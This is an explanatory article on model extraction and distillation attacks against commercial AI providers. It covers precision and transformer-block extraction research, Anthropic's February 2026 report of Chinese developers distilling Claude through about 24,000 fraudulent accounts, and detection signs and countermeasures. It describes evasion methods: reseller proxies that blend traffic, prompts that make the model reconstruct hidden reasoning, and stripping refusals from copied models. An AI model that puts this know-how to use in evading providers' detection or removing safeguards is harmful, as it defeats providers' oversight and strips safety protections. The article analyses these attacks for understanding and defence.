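Smaller details about a model leak more easily. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a single API call to work out which number format a model uses for its scores. They found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use the 16-bit BF16 format, while GPT-4 uses a 32-bit format.

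In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (December 2026), Zheng, Chen and Dong went much further under laboratory conditions. They recovered a complete transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times between their input and their last layer. The block had 1,049,088 parameters, and they used less than half a query per parameter. With BF16 arithmetic, the copy's output differed from the original's by less than 1%.

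To do this, they had to know the block's design, feed it any numbers they chose and read its raw output. A customer of a commercial API can do none of these things. The customer sends tokens, which pass through every block in turn, and gets back text. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) reports that APIs usually return at most 20 probabilities per token. Their result doesn't threaten today's APIs, but it removes one reason for thinking them safe, because Carlini and colleagues had listed the block's internal structure among the obstacles to full extraction.

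### Copying behaviour by distillation

Distillation avoids these obstacles because the copier doesn't need the original parameters. A developer sends prompts to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to produce them. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(token *i*),

where *p*(token *i*) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, and *N* is the number of tokens. A token to which the student gives 20% adds 1.61 to the sum, and one to which it gives 60% adds 0.51. The student can be smaller than the teacher and have a different design. The method needs only text, so the changes that providers made in 2024 have no effect on it.

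Developers regularly distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and they can also distil a rival's. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A team that has saved such answers can reuse them without paying the provider again.

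A teacher can also write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts. Grading is useful for reinforcement learning, in which the student tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Distillation itself is not illegal, but OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid such use of its own output without permission.

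### Anthropic's report of February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using Claude in this way. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |
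| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced data for training a model to reason. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

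Anthropic didn't sell Claude in China, so the developers got access through resellers. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic did not say how many of those accounts were among the 24,000.

The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each (16,000,000 / 24,000). If each round of a coding session counts as one exchange, an ordinary programmer would reach that number after about 13 sessions of 50 rounds. A lifetime limit of 500 exchanges per account would have blocked many legitimate customers, and the developers could still have made the same 16 million exchanges with 32,000 accounts, a third more than they used.

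The number of requests per account varied widely, though. Anthropic said that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means between 200 and 1,000, each sent an average of between 3,400 and 17,000 requests, so a volume limit would have caught more of Moonshot's accounts than the overall average suggests.

The public evidence for the report comes from Anthropic alone. It attributed the campaigns "with high confidence" using network addresses, request metadata and other technical signs. It said it traced the metadata to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it released none of these records. Other companies corroborated the attribution in some cases, but Anthropic did not say which companies or cases. A provider is well placed to count its own traffic, so the totals are more reliable than the claims about who was behind the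 campaigns. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the report to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

### Signs of distillation in the traffic

Anthropic looked for repetition, narrow focus and coordination. It gave the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any customer might send that once, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one skill that is valuable for training. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns.

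These signs are weak in a single request but add up over many, as *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out. Suppose 5% of ordinary requests and 15% of a distiller's requests fit a suspicious template. The table shows how many matches a provider would count.

| Requests examined | Matches expected from ordinary use | Matches found |
|---|---|---|
| 670 from one distiller's account | 34, give or take 6 | 101 |
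| 670 from one account where a tenth of the traffic is distillation | 34, give or take 6 | 40 |
| 67,000 from 100 such mixed accounts | 3,350, give or take 56 | 4,020 |

Mixing in other customers' requests hides the distiller in any one account, but the excess is obvious if the provider can link the accounts and count their requests together. Real customers vary far more than this calculation assumes, so a provider would need to see a larger excess before acting.

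Legitimate work can also produce repetitive, narrowly focused queries, such as when a company sorts 50,000 customer emails with one prompt or a researcher runs a benchmark. Coordination between accounts whose owners claim to be unrelated is better evidence of copying, because honest customers have little reason to hide a connection.

### Making the answers less useful

Anthropic responded by tightening checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the types fraudsters had exploited most. It also began sharing technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised US companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

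Providers can also limit what the answers contain. Many hide the model's reasoning or show only a summary, so that a rival can't train on it. DeepSeek's prompts show one way around this, which is to ask the model to explain a finished answer so that it writes new reasoning. Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for ordinary users to find where an answer went wrong.

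The three agencies went further and recommended that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less. This could work, since a student model learns its teacher's mistakes too. But if few customers are distillers, even an accurate detector can flag more innocent accounts than guilty ones, as with other misuse, and the innocent customers would also get altered answers. So would ordinary users who share a relay's accounts with a distiller.

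Secretly degrading answers is hard to justify on suspicion alone. A legitimate customer who doesn't notice that an answer is subtly worse may put faulty code into a product, whereas one whose request is blocked at least knows it. Distillers may notice sooner, because the agencies report that they use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A provider with strong evidence can close the account instead.

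Researchers are looking for methods with fewer side effects. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a way of choosing tokens meant to hinder distillation without making the answers worse, and *Let Them Steal* (2026) proposes a honeypot that traps extraction attempts. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards that would not affect legitimate customers, but gave no test results.

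### The dispute between the US and China

The agencies' advisory named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. It said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. It also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

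The agencies published no underlying records, and some details in their advisory are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and both American models came out in August 2025 or later. Even if the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, the dates would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can use without a fraudulent account because OpenAI publishes its weights. These errors are a reason not to treat the advisory as independent proof of Anthropic's claims, though they don't show that the main accusation is false.

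US officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official quoted by AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. The two governments were partly arguing about different things, because Anthropic and the US agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate method and object to the fraudulent accounts and the breach of the providers' terms.

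| Claim | Who makes it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers train models on American models' answers | Anthropic, US agencies, Reuters | Papers by Alibaba and university researchers describe doing so |
| Three developers used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges | Anthropic | Anthropic's own account only |
| Six companies distilled American models on an industrial scale | US agencies | The agencies' own account, with errors in its details |
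| Distillation is the main reason for China's progress | An unnamed US official | None, and two people familiar with Chinese developers disagree |

Those two people told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation contributed, because a small set of well-chosen examples can improve a model noticeably. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's report, but its 150,000 exchanges were still 30 times the number of o1 answers that the Shanghai researchers selected. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the developers could do for their own models.

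Anthropic also argues that distilled models are dangerous because they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Whether they keep them depends on what the developer copying the model wants. *Let Them Steal* cites work from 2024 in which researchers copied a model's safety behaviour along with its abilities. A developer could instead leave the refusals out of the training data, and the original provider could not restore them.
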